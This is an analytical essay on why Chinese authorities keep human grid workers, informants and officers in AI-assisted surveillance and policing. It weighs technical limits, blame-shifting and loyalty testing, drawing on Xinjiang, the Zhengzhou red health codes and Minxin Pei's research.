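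Xinyang has also put chatbots into more than 10,000 neighbourhood WeChat groups. By August 2026 they had answered over 110,000 enquiries and collected 1,025 complaints and 2,264 leads about problems. Judging by these numbers, the chatbots mostly answer questions. When a resident asked how to open a café, the chatbot listed the permits she would need, and the grid worker for her area then messaged her the address of the office. In Suqian, Jiangsu, similar assistants sort residents' suggestions and forward them to grid workers.

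These official accounts cover how much people use the systems, but not how often the model sends a case to the wrong place. They are still reasonable evidence that the systems exist and handle real cases. In these cases, the software decides who should look at a problem. People still have to notice most of the problems and go to the scene.

Patents describe much more ambitious tools. In February 2026 China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, published a collection of them, most dating from 2025. Several involve grid workers directly, either as a source of data or as the people who receive the warnings:

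- A research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government proposes to predict incidents from the data that grid workers upload on their handheld devices.
- Huawei has filed a patent for a neural network that works out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph.
- Sichuan University combines video, social media and sensors to send grid workers real-time warnings.

Others try to forecast what particular people will do. Guizhou Normal University suggests using OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" for predicting incidents, using data such as a person's "personality traits" and long-term emotional state. A university in Chongqing has designed a system to monitor petitioners, people who take grievances against officials or others to the authorities. In the rooms where petitioners meet officials, cameras and noise sensors would look for strong emotion and alert the police. The system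 would also rate people as high risk if they had been without steady work for more than a year or had reportedly not left home for seven days. In 2017, Xinjiang's app had a similar category for people who seldom used their front door. In both cases, somebody has to watch the door to provide this information, and a grid worker is an obvious candidate.

China Media Project leaves open whether the authorities will fully deploy these systems. A patent does not require a customer or a working product, and the applicants include universities, which do not manage neighbourhoods. The Fujian Police Academy, which has a patent for detecting crowds before they become protests, is closer to the people who might use such a tool, but its patent is still only evidence of interest.

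The systems that official reports show in use mainly sort events. Patents describe systems that score people, but no one has established that any of these are in use. A city has much more incentive to publicise a chatbot that helps with café permits than software that rates petitioners, so the absence of such software from newspaper reports is weak evidence that no one is using it.

National policy favours keeping people in these systems. Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI+" initiative in 2024 to spread AI through the economy and society. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, said the plan would include a security system in which AI and people work together, and whose functions would include early warnings. *善用AI为基层治理提效升温* (2026), a commentary for local officials from 人民论坛网, tells them to treat technology as an aid to their duties and to reject the idea that technology is everything.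 These texts make human involvement an explicit aim, but they do not specify whether people are there to restrain the software or to do what it cannot.

Local law has begun to cover the technology used in grid management. Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed a draft of the city's grid regulation that included a section on building AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks by themselves. The adopted regulation has a chapter on digital and intelligent support but no separate heading for agents.

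### What a grid worker may do alone

Grid workers can knock on doors, ask questions, record information, and advise or persuade residents. Mittelstaedt found that they had no investigative powers, and that in Jianyang they did public security work "under the guidance of the police". No national law defined their position at the time, so their duties depended heavily on local rules and leaders.

Puyang's regulation now prohibits putting licences, penalties and compulsory measures that the law reserves for government agencies on the list of grid tasks. A neighbourhood party secretary explained to 马 how this works in a food shop. A grid worker can check the date on a packet and ask the shopkeeper to take expired food off the shelf. The food regulator determines whether loose meat has gone bad or where it came from, and can also punish the seller.

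An elderly man in one of Puyang's largest housing estates had filled the shared space on his staircase with waste cardboard, and the grid worker could not order him to clear it either. Neighbourhood staff first won over his children, and the grid worker then visited him several times until he agreed to let it go. If he had kept refusing, the next step would presumably have been to ask a department with enforcement powers to act.

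Police officers have much broader powers than grid workers. The People's Police Law allows officers to stop and question people they suspect of an offence and, in some circumstances, take them to a station. If nobody answers the door, an officer can therefore take further action, whereas a grid worker can only come back later or report the refusal. A case must go to the police or another authorised agency when it requires investigating an offence, imposing a penalty or using compulsion.

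In practice, departments have often pushed their own work across this boundary onto grid workers. In *减少任务摊派，让网格员轻装上阵*, 李凯旋 (2026) interviewed Wen Tao, a 26-year-old grid worker in Yibin, Sichuan. He used to have to visit residents who had complained to the city hotline about things such as illegal building, sometimes before the responsible department arrived. He had no authority to deal with the building, so he could only calm people down. One of Yibin's districts now forbids departments from making grids responsible for law enforcement and the hotline from sending cases straight to them. *让网格员“轻装上阵”* (2026), a commentary from the state news site 光明网, likewise calls for the police and other agencies to step in when a problem needs specialists. Automatic sorting could make such rules harder to keep, since a system can forward residents' messages directly to grid workers in seconds, including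 those that departments should handle.

In Puyang, grid workers may refuse tasks that are not on the approved list, and superiors may not punish them for refusing. This rule protects workers from extra work but gives them no say over what the police do to a person on a watch list.

Grid workers lack formal powers, but their reports can still harm residents. Zhao and Douglas-Jones found that workers in Bao'an, a district of Shenzhen, rated rental buildings partly on how cooperative the people there were, and that the district attached the ratings to landlords' and tenants' credit records. In Panyu, a district of nearby Guangzhou, a good rating could earn a family points towards a place for their child in a public school, so tenants had a reason to let grid workers in even though they could legally refuse.

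## The view that people remain because machines cannot do the work

The simplest explanation for why China still sends grid workers to people's homes is that machines cannot do the job yet. Minxin Pei makes the fullest case for this in *The Sentinel State* (2024), arguing that Chinese surveillance depends on labour and on the party's ability to organise people, and that technology helps those people without replacing them. Most of his evidence predates the AI systems now used to sort cases in Henan, so some parts of his argument hold up better today than others.

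### What informants and watchers can do

According to Pei, after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, party leaders wanted surveillance to help them stop the next movement before anyone took to the streets. In his interview with Kuo, he calls this preventive repression. It requires the authorities to find out what people are planning and frighten them out of it. A camera records a crowd only after it has gathered, which is too late.

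The party also had people long before it had equipment. In the 1980s local police did not even have cameras to photograph crime scenes, Pei said in a 2024 radio interview, WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network*. China was poor but its ruling party was highly organised, so the party used labour in place of money and technology. Advanced equipment arrived in about 2009, when the human network was already sixty years old.

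Most of that network consists of informants. Pei estimated their number from county yearbooks, which record local achievements and in some cases disclose how many informants the county has. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he puts the most common type at 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. He calls this a rough estimate, and it excludes informants whom the police recruit for themselves, such as taxi drivers, couriers and car park attendants.

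*Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) cites a police gazette from Shaanxi province that gives a rare breakdown of what police informants do. About 10 percent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 percent watch places such as railway stations and shopping malls, and the remaining half pass on whatever they hear. A camera could do much of the work at a railway station, but it could not join an underground church and win its members' trust.

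*Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei 2024) describes how informants in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, told the police in 2008 that middle-school teachers were trying to organise a strike, and also gave details of a planned group petition. No camera would have picked up either plan, but the teachers were organising online, and software that reads messages might well find them today.

Informants also contribute less than their number suggests. Pei told WBUR that local government reports show an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant, so at least 60 percent reported nothing. He thinks many people sign up because refusing is risky, and then avoid spying on their neighbours. A taxi driver who refuses, for instance, could have trouble renewing his licence, which he has to do every year.

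Only about 3 percent of what informants report is "enemy intelligence", the official term for information about dissidents, banned religious groups and suspected terrorists. On Pei's figures, the whole network would produce 4 to 6 million reports, perhaps 120,000 to 185,000 of them about these people and groups. Most of the rest describes what the public thinks about issues such as unemployment and house prices. Software that analyses social media can already collect some of that information.

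The authorities more closely watch people they already consider risky. Pei estimates that two national watch lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners and former soldiers. Local officials and informants have to confirm where these people are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign a team of five to watch one person. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take at least 36 million people, so officials must reserve these teams for a few.

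Pei also says that the police can locate almost anyone through a mobile phone, but still need officers to go and look because people can switch a phone off or wrap it in foil, and can defeat facial recognition with a mask. In Xinjiang, evading phone tracking made more work for officers, because a phone that vanished from the network was itself grounds for a visit.

The protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022 show how the police combine the two methods. Many protesters hid their faces but carried their phones. The police used location data to work out who had been in the area and then visited them, Pei told WBUR. Neither phone data nor the millions of informants had helped the police prevent the protests, because the people who took part were not on the watch lists.

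### Records that do not connect

To replace the officer who checks an alert, a program would need the information that the officer goes out to collect. Some of it already exists in other departments' databases, which officials call "information islands". According to *Information capacity and social order* (2022), an article about local government in China, officials adopted high-tech platforms to deal with this lack of integration.

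When record systems are not linked, an ordinary event such as a move to another province can look like a disappearance. An officer then visits the family, a visit that would be unnecessary if the systems were linked.

Linking separate data systems is partly a technical job, and Xinyang managed to connect 27 for its grid platform. But departments also have reasons not to share information, as the separate branches of the police did before Golden Shield. The leadership, too, has a reason to tolerate some separation. Pei argues that it spreads surveillance across many organisations because a single secret police force with all the information and agents could turn on the party. A ruler with that fear would keep several organisations even if the software were perfect.

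Connecting databases also spreads their mistakes. If an official mistypes one digit of a car's number plate, the system may flag the driver at the next petrol station as someone other than the owner and send someone to investigate. Officials in Xinjiang had many chances to make such mistakes, because they collected residents' data with at least two apps besides the IJOP app, one for home visits and one for migrant workers. Human Rights Watch cites local government reports that both fed into the platform. Officials can correct bad records during visits, but they also introduce many of the errors then.

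### Languages the software handles badly

Systems that analyse messages or speech are also weaker in regions where many residents do not use Mandarin. This has mattered more since the Ethnic Unity Law took effect in mid-2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Enforcing it requires knowing what people write and say in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh or Mongolian.

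In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) describe tests of AI models in minority languages. The models still wrote hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. Lopez and Ottinger conclude that AI is worse at policing such content than people tend to assume, and that the law requires more than AI can yet do.

The tests are only indirect evidence about police work. They measured whether a model refuses a request, while a police system has to recognise offending messages written by others. A model that can write hate speech in Kazakh must be fairly proficient in the language, so its failure to refuse may come from its safety training instead. The police may also have better tools than the public. Lopez and Ottinger find that the state has made progress in building data for minority languages, but that this progress has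 not reached commercial models.

The gap may not last long. In October 2026, the Tibetan news site Phayul reported in *China accelerates DeepZang AI upgrades under ‘ethnic integration’ agenda* (2026) that work on a Tibetan-language AI system had sped up. Until such systems are good enough, the authorities need officials who speak the language.

Lopez and Ottinger also make a point almost opposite to Pei's. They think the law covers so much of daily life that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce it, so machines will have to do the work even if they do it badly at first.

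### A rare threat among a million people

False alarms are the strongest technical reason for having a person check alerts. They would be a problem even with complete records and a very good detector, because the people the authorities are looking for are rare.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people in a region of one million are planning an attack, and a program screens everyone. It correctly flags 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, which would be extraordinary accuracy for software that predicts violence. The police receive the names of 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, or 101 innocent people for every attacker.

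The result depends mostly on how often the program wrongly flags an innocent person, as the table shows for the same million people.

| Method | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| Program that wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 10 |
| First program, then a separate check that is equally accurate | 98 | 100 | 1 |

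The separate check in the last row helps a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first program. A second program using the same records would tend to repeat the errors. An officer who visits can learn something that isn't in the records, such as that the man who bought three times his usual amount of fertiliser has rented another field. A person therefore has to sort the alerts, and usually has to leave the office to do it.

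The calculation shows that a detector needs an independent check, which a visit can provide, but it does not show that a person must always do the checking. If a farm register or a satellite image could show the extra field, a second program could clear the farmer as easily as an officer could.

The number of visits also depends on how often the program runs. If two officers spend an hour on each of the 10,098 names, the visits would occupy about ten officers for a year, which a region of a million people could easily spare. If the program ran every day and produced a new set of errors each time, the visits would need nearly 3,700 officers. UHRP cites an estimate that Xinjiang had about 4,800 police and other security staff per million people in 2017. The program would often flag the same people again, so the burden would be lower, but a system that runs continuously can still occupy a very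 large police force.

All of this assumes that the authorities want to avoid punishing innocent people, or at least to avoid the problems that causes. That assumption fits Xinjiang in the late 2010s poorly. In 2019 Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in political education camps, out of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The upper figure works out to about 77,000 per million, more than seven times as many people as the imaginary program would flag. The visiting officers were not reducing a long list of suspects to a handful of attackers. The argument from false alarms works much better for fraud warnings or ordinary crime, where a wrong alert wastes police time and annoys someone whose cooperation the police want.

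### Work that needs a body

Some work needs a person on the spot however good the data are. A program can select a home for a search, but someone has to enter it, look in the cupboards and deal with anyone who objects. Phone searches in Xinjiang also needed officers to make people hand over their phones. Traffic police stopped a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet while he was driving. Armed officers from a special weapons unit then demanded his phone and plugged it into a device that searched it, choosing from several cables for different models. They returned the phone after five minutes.

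The Covid lockdowns tested this on a national scale. In *China's Sentinel State* (2024), Pei told Parete that facial recognition cameras were of little use once people were indoors. The authorities relied on phone tracking to restrict people's movements and on grid workers to monitor households and provide services. Pei estimated that about half the population probably complied out of self-interest, which made the lockdowns easier to enforce than an unpopular political order would be.

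Grid workers' ordinary duties are also hard to automate. Before the pandemic, they included pest control and handing out birth-control supplies, according to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*. A city that already pays people to do this work can have them check a few alerts at little extra cost. That may keep people in the system even where a machine could do the checking.

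Machines also have running costs. Pei told Cheung that people wrongly expect high technology to save money. Facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and the equipment needs regular upgrades. Local governments pay about 85 percent of domestic security spending, and many are short of money. Pei expects an economic slowdown to affect the technology first and more seriously. This differs from the claim that machines can't do the work, because a local government might keep a grid worker on 3,000 yuan a month when a machine could replace her but would cost more.

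### Tired eyes in Xinjiang

Working for the IJOP platform exhausted officials. In 2019, Human Rights Watch quoted one official lamenting that colleagues had "worked so hard" for the platform that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". The organisation called the work "grueling" and questioned how long the authorities could sustain so many investigations, but thought they might later automate more of the data collection.

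These officials could not safely slow down. The campaign that sent them to people's homes also targeted officials whom their superiors thought disloyal, and failure was especially dangerous for officials from ethnic minorities. Minority officials were also the most likely to speak a resident's language, so the greatest threat fell on the people best able to interpret what the software could not.

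One official's remark cannot show how hard everyone worked, but it is consistent with a system that gave somebody the task of checking every unexplained absence or borrowed car. It counts against any claim that the authorities had simply automated repression. It also counts slightly against the technical explanation, because much of the exhausting work consisted of checks that fairly simple software could have made unnecessary, such as comparing a missing person's name with a list of detainees before sending an officer out. The authorities had the money to build the platform but apparently did not prioritize saving their staff's time.

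Elsewhere in China, the strain could grow if discontent spreads. The watch lists cover slightly less than 1 percent of the population. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1 percent to protest or other anti-government activity. Cameras and software could handle many more names without much difficulty, but the local officials who have to keep track of those people would reach their limit first.

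### What should happen as the machines improve

If people remain only because machines can't do the work, the authorities should withdraw them as the machines improve, starting with the easiest tasks. Something like this has happened in Xinyang, where software has taken over the sorting of grid workers' reports. But neither this change nor the arrival of a few police robots shows whether the total number of enforcers has fallen.

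The four jobs should also change at different speeds. Data collection should shrink as databases connect and sensors improve. Verification should shrink more slowly, because an officer at the door can still notice things that no database contains. Arrests and home searches should be among the last tasks that machines take over. The technical explanation accounts well for what people did in these three jobs in the late 2010s and for much of what they do now.

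This view poorly explains why people make the final decision. Once an officer has reported back and the file is complete, deciding whether to detain someone requires no physical work or local visits. In the Landasoft files, administrators gave people scores out of 100. Even a 1990s computer could have compared each score with a cut-off and issued the order. Its decisions might have been bad, but several former officials described people following the software or a quota with little thought. If the authorities accepted decisions of that quality, technical limits cannot be why they had people make them.

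A defender of the technical view could answer that a decision-maker weighs things a score leaves out, such as whether an arrest would set off a protest in the village. That is a fair point about difficult cases, but it is much less convincing when an official approves a long list of names in an afternoon.

Defenders of this view also dispute the prediction that human enforcers will disappear, arguing that better sensors find more things to investigate and so create more alerts and more work. If engineers in the imaginary region cut the rate of wrongful flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from about 10,000 to about 1,000. But if the authorities then used equally accurate programs to look for 20 kinds of threat instead of one, they would have about 20,000 false alarms, twice as many as before the improvement, although some people would appear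 on more than one list.

Officials do seem to expand their aims in this way. The Ethnic Unity Law requires local governments to strengthen early warning of "major risks and hazards" in ethnic affairs, a category broad enough to produce alerts indefinitely. Pei told Parete that the demand for security can seem insatiable, citing the purchase of more surveillance cameras than the authorities need. He also discussed a planned national online identity scheme that might help the authorities catch the last 2 or 3 percent of internet activity that escapes them. Someone would then have to watch the people it identified, harass them, and do it again if they kept posting.

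The reply is plausible, but it makes the technical explanation hard to test by counting staff, because a fall in numbers could mean that machines have replaced people and a rise could mean that machines have created more work for them. A better test is whether people still have to do specific tasks that software can already perform to the authorities' own standard. Assigning a fallen tree to the right department was one such task, and people in Xinyang no longer do it. However, people were still required to approve detentions, even when a score or a quota had already decided them.

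## The view that people remain to carry the blame

If a detention order proves to be a mistake, superiors can punish the official who signed it, whereas they would have nobody to punish if a score alone had decided the detention. This could explain why officials in Xinjiang kept approving lists of names that a score or a quota had already determined.

Software cannot be fired or expelled from the party. If a platform acting alone detained a powerful man's nephew, or cleared someone who later attacked a market, investigators would have to ask who bought it, set its rules and ordered its use, and those people are senior. If an officer's name is on the file, the investigation can stop with that officer. Signing takes seconds, and nobody has to admit that the signature protects senior officials. This view can account for keeping a person who adds almost nothing to a decision, which is harder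 to explain on technical grounds.

### Pledges, vetoes and paper trails

Chinese officials were held personally accountable for results long before they had this software. The head of a county or township typically signs a responsibility contract with the level above, pledging to meet a list of targets over the year. The head then has subordinates sign similar pledges, and they do the same with their own subordinates, passing the targets down to the lowest rank.

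Officials earn points for meeting most targets, but a few are veto targets, and failing one cancels the credit for everything else. Public order has been a veto target since 1991. A township head who does well on growth, roads and schools can therefore lose the year's bonus and any chance of promotion over one large protest.

A 2015 Zhengzhou city government order, *关于进一步做好防范打击和处置非法集资工作的意见*, shows how this works for illegal fundraising, in which companies take the public's savings without permission and often lose them. The order gives county and district governments overall responsibility for the problem in their territory. It warns that such schemes very easily lead to mass petitions, and it relies on the city's grids to settle trouble at its source. District leaders in Zhengzhou therefore had a personal interest in keeping cheated investors quiet.

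People who may be blamed want proof that they did their part, such as photographs, signed forms and location records. Officials call keeping this proof "leaving traces". In Touzha, a town in Ningxia, Mittelstaedt found that grid workers could earn 15 of 100 points for recording residents' opinions and 10 more for keeping a journal of them, compared with 15 for providing services. Grid workers are also easy to blame because they are contract staff outside the civil service.

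The paperwork grows with the number of offices that require proof. *Formalism eased for grassroots authorities* (Chen, 2025) describes a community in Jingmen, Hubei province, that used to have 44 plaques on its walls, each for a task with its own records and assessments.

### Why an officer would confirm almost every alert

Blame can fall on the officer or on the system. Suppose an officer visits a man who bought three times his usual amount of fertiliser, believes his story about a rented field and closes the alert. If the man then builds a bomb, superiors can check the IJOP records to see who cleared him. Officials in Xinjiang also risked punishment for leniency itself.

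An officer who detains a harmless man can defend the decision by pointing to the alert. Some superiors gave their officers this excuse by telling them that "computers cannot lie." There is little evidence that the officers used it. The checkpoint officer who told Alim that "they" updated the list every day was disclaiming responsibility, but he was talking to a former detainee, not a superior. A disciplinary file would be much better evidence because it would show whether superiors accepted the excuse.

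If they did accept it, and also punished officers for missed threats, the officer at the door faced these outcomes:

| | The person was planning an attack | The person was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer confirms the alert** | Success, perhaps praise | No penalty, because the alert justifies the detention |
| **Officer clears the person** | Superiors blame the officer by name | No penalty and no reward |

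Confirming that a man is a threat never hurts the officer, but clearing him sometimes does, so even an officer who is nearly certain that the man is harmless does better by confirming. Superiors can also spot a missed attack more easily than a mistaken detention. Everyone hears about an attack the police missed, but when they detain a harmless man, no attack follows and the detention looks just like a success.

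The imbalance in penalties has to be extreme, though, because real threats are so rare. In the imaginary region of a million people, the program flagged 10,098 people, including 99 attackers. Suppose an officer loses 1,000 points for missing an attacker and none for a wrongful detention. The officer then loses an expected 9.8 points by clearing an average person on the list and none by confirming the flag. If superiors deduct just 10 points for a wrongful detention, the expected loss from confirming rises to 9.9 points, and the officer should clear the average case. If the officer has also seen a new heater or a rented field, the chance of an attack is far below average and clearing is clearly the better choice.

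So a heavier penalty for missed threats is not enough. The penalty for wrongful detention must also be close to zero, or superiors must rarely discover wrongful detentions. If they discover one in twenty, the expected penalty falls from 10 points to half a point, and the officer again confirms the average case. Both conditions are plausible for Xinjiang in 2017 and 2018, but less so for a fraud warning in Shanghai, where the person wrongly flagged can complain.

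On the app's electricity form, closing a case took less work than passing it on, which created a slight incentive in the other direction. The monthly scoring that Guo found in Shaanxi penalised missed trouble, but it applied to neighbourhood staff, who did not decide on detentions. Establishing whether officers confirmed nearly everything requires counts of people checked and detained, which exist for only a few places.

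If they did, verification filtered out almost nobody. The blame view can explain why the authorities paid for it anyway, but so can the more ordinary explanation that superiors wanted a real check and ruined it by setting the penalties badly.

### The red codes of Zhengzhou

In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used pandemic software to stop a protest, and the party then had to decide whom to blame.

Health codes were colours in a phone app that determined whether people could enter public places and use services. People scanned a code posted at the entrance, and the app showed their colour. Red was only for people infected with the coronavirus and their close contacts, and people with a red code could not move about freely.

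On 18 April 2022 four small banks in Henan province shut down online withdrawals, supposedly to upgrade their systems. They then refused to pay out at the counter as well, saying they were helping the police investigate a financial crime linked to a shareholder. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money and protest outside the banking regulator.

In June the depositors' health codes started turning red. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that several said this happened when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. The reason shown on some codes was that the holder had arrived from abroad and was in quarantine. Travelling companions with no money in the banks kept their green codes, according to *必须维护健康码的科学性严肃性* (2022), an editorial in the Chinese edition of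 Global Times.

Officials first blamed the software. Staff on the city's hotline told callers that they had found problems in the "big data information database", which was being improved. Health hotline staff did not know which department had assigned the codes. City hotline staff also told Global Times that the red codes had not come from the city level and that the city could not deal with them.

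This explanation lasted about a week, until the city's discipline commission, which investigates party members, announced on 22 June that officials had turned the codes red on purpose. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names Feng Xianbin as the person chiefly responsible. He ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic control centre and was executive deputy head of Zhengzhou's political-legal commission. He and his deputy, who led the city's Communist Youth League, made the decision. They gave the job to an official responsible for social stability, another who managed health codes, and the deputy manager of a local data company.

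The five officials turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. Only 446 of the depositors had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. Chen explains in *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* that the other 871 were outside Henan and had scanned pictures of Zhengzhou site codes that other people had shared. The software had apparently matched everyone who scanned a Zhengzhou code against a list of the banks' customers. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one depositor said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red.

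Feng Xianbin lost his party title and his job. His deputy received a serious party warning and was demoted, and the other three received lighter disciplinary penalties. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. A Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were punishments within the party and that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. Two days later, a national health official said that health codes were only for epidemic control, according to *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (Zhang, 2022).

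This case supports part of the view that people remain to carry the blame. Officials first blamed the database, and when people stopped believing them, the party named five people as responsible. The discipline commission said that Feng Xianbin and his deputy had acted without authorisation. That finding protected everyone above them, but it may be true. As a senior official in the body that coordinates stability maintenance, Feng had good reason to keep angry depositors out of the city even without orders.

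But the case also seriously weakens the view. Once the five had acted, the software restricted 1,317 people without an officer having to stop each one, and the party still found people to punish. To assign blame, it needed to know only who had given the order and who had carried it out.

Nor did the punishments settle the matter. In July Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were turning red again.

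### "Formalism at the fingertips"

The national leadership has complained for years about officials who protect themselves with records. It calls this formalism, meaning carrying out the steps of a task without achieving anything. In 2019 the party's General Office told officials to limit veto targets and to stop routinely demanding signed pledges.

The campaign turned to apps in December 2023, when the party's cyberspace commission issued *关于防治“指尖上的形式主义”的若干意见*, opinions on preventing "formalism at the fingertips". Officials were not to treat records of work as a substitute for results, or demand unnecessary screenshots and videos from subordinates. In principle, government apps were not to have compulsory check-ins, points rankings or counts of time spent online. The opinions also gave responsibility for each app to the organisations that run and use it.

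In January 2026 the State Council's General Office turned much of this into formal rules. *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized* (Lin, 2026) reports that the rules bar counties and lower levels, in principle, from developing their own apps for internal work, and forbid using apps for disguised inspections. A draft national standard followed in June. *政务App多头采集、过度留痕* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that it would also stop offices from demanding unnecessary records of where staff have been.

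The signs of progress all come from official sources. Central departments cut the forms they send to townships and villages by 57.2 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *减负增效添干劲 实干担当谱新篇* (2026). The article also describes a checklist in Guangxi that is meant to stop departments from issuing documents that push responsibility onto lower levels. Xinhua's *为基层减负 促实干担当* (2026) reports that the number of forms the average township in Hainan fills in each month fell from 96 to 26.

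Grassroots staff still describe the old habits. On a page where People's Daily and its website collect complaints, one official describes handling hotline cases that the province passes down to counties. When somebody complained about an obstructed street, staff used to clear it, tell the resident and close the case with a short description. Now they must also explain how they verified the complaint, when they dealt with it and what they would say publicly. If anything is missing, the case comes back. On busy days the official writes more than ten of these reports. In January 2026 a People's Daily article, *新表象老病根，这些形式主义得治*, listed excessive record-keeping and shifting responsibility among the problems that persisted in some places.

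The campaign is good evidence that officials throughout the system keep records to protect themselves and push responsibility downwards, since the leadership is unlikely to have invented such an embarrassing problem. It does little to show that the leadership wants this, because Beijing has spent years trying to reduce the practice. However, it has done so through inspections and by publicising offenders, which give officials new reasons to keep records.

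All three sets of app rules make an exception for security and emergencies. The rules do not define the exception closely, and it could easily cover the tools that police and stability maintenance offices use. If so, those tools can still include check-ins and rankings, in the work where a wrong decision harms residents most.

The draft standard would also require an AI agent in a government app to log how it reached its decisions, which tools it called and what data it used, so that others can audit it and determine who is responsible. Superiors could then trace a mistake to the office that ran the agent without having a person review every decision. The drafters evidently think that someone can be held responsible for automated decisions.

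### The moral crumple zone

Concern about operators taking the blame for machines extends beyond China. Elish (2019) named the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

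One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly to a stall and had less than four and a half minutes to recover. American news reports focused more on their errors than on the sensors, which the manufacturer already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

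Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped blame. Their only sign that the machine had malfunctioned was that patients said they were in pain, and investigators had months to trace the fault to the software before the public heard of it.

By this comparison, an officer who verifies alerts is badly exposed to blame. She spoke to the man at the door and could in theory have realized he was deceiving her, even if she had only ten minutes and forty more visits to make. A checkpoint officer who is ordered to make an immediate arrest is closer to the Therac-25 technician, because he cannot judge whether the order is sound. If blame is the reason for keeping people, it is a better reason for keeping the first officer than the second.

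The five people punished in Zhengzhou fit the idea badly. They made the decision and carried it out, so the blame mostly went to the right people. Still, blaming them protected the technology, much as Elish would expect. Officials treated the affair as the misuse of a sound tool and did not explain in the announcement how a few people had been able to use it to restrict more than a thousand others.

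Elish's idea also depends on publicity. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when newspapers and the public want to know who was at fault. The Xinjiang authorities detained people largely in secret, so an officer there had more to fear from superiors than from the press. Elish also describes where blame falls, whether by accident or by design, but she does not argue that organisations employ operators in order to have someone to blame.

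### A reason for keeping people, or a result of it

Every organisation that employs people sometimes blames them, so an officer's punishment is very weak evidence of why the officer was there. Responsibility contracts, veto targets, and the police stations and neighbourhood offices that receive the alerts are all older than the platforms. Officials could simply have added the software to a system that already held people responsible by name.

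The number of enforcers is also hard to explain this way. If the authorities mainly wanted someone to answer for detentions, one official in each county could sign the lists, and they would not need hundreds of thousands of grid workers in a single province. The need for someone to blame might explain why an official signs, but it can't explain most of the visits grid workers make.

A junior officer also protects the county head less than the theory assumes. The head has signed a pledge too, and a riot can trigger the veto no matter who closed the alert. Blaming the officer may soften the head's punishment, but preventing the riot would protect the head better. The head therefore has a reason to want officers who check alerts properly, and penalties that make officers confirm every alert discourage such checking. The head's interest is different when a mistake leads to no public incident,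 as with most wrongful detentions, because superiors will not hear about the error and the head needs no scapegoat.

The blame view is strongest where a decision could cause a scandal and the person involved adds little except a name to hold responsible. Approving a list of detentions fits that description, at least once the detentions become public, but checking an electricity meter does not.

Internal documents could show whether officials intended to keep people in the process to take the blame. The strongest evidence would be minutes of a meeting at which officials rejected letting software approve detentions because nobody would be answerable. A design specification would also help if it required an officer's signature at a step where the officer could neither see the evidence nor refuse. If the officer had the file, enough time and the power to refuse, the signature might be part of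 a real check. Disciplinary rules could show whether officers were excused for following a wrong alert and severely punished for overriding a correct one. Among published texts, the draft standard for government apps comes closest to such evidence because it explicitly calls for responsibility to be traceable, but it would use a log to achieve this.

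## The view that people remain so that their loyalty can be tested

According to the loyalty view, one reason people in China still do work that software increasingly directs is that their visits, reports and arrests show the party who obeys. An AI agent's log can record which office ran the agent and what data it used, but it can't show whether an official would detain a neighbour when told to. Superiors can find that out only by giving the order. The view also holds that having done such work ties people to the regime.

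### Why rulers cannot see loyalty

Every ruler relies on people who could turn against him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that the weapons and organisation soldiers use to put down a ruler's opponents also allow them to overthrow him, or to demand major concessions for not doing so. The ruler can't find out who is loyal by asking, because a disloyal officer would give the same answer as a loyal one.

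Sheena Greitens, in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), explains that rulers organise their security forces according to the threat they fear most. Rulers who mainly fear a coup divide the forces into rival agencies and recruit from groups they trust, while those who mainly fear the public do better with a unified force drawn from the whole population, because it gathers better information. This makes it hard to guard against both threats at once. The authorities in Xinjiang faced a similar problem, because they relied on minority officials to talk to residents but suspected those officials of sympathising with the residents.

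Making officials carry out repression could help in part by revealing which of them secretly oppose it. An official who thinks the policy is wrong can easily clap at a political meeting, but will find it much harder to report a family for praying or sign for the detention of an old classmate.

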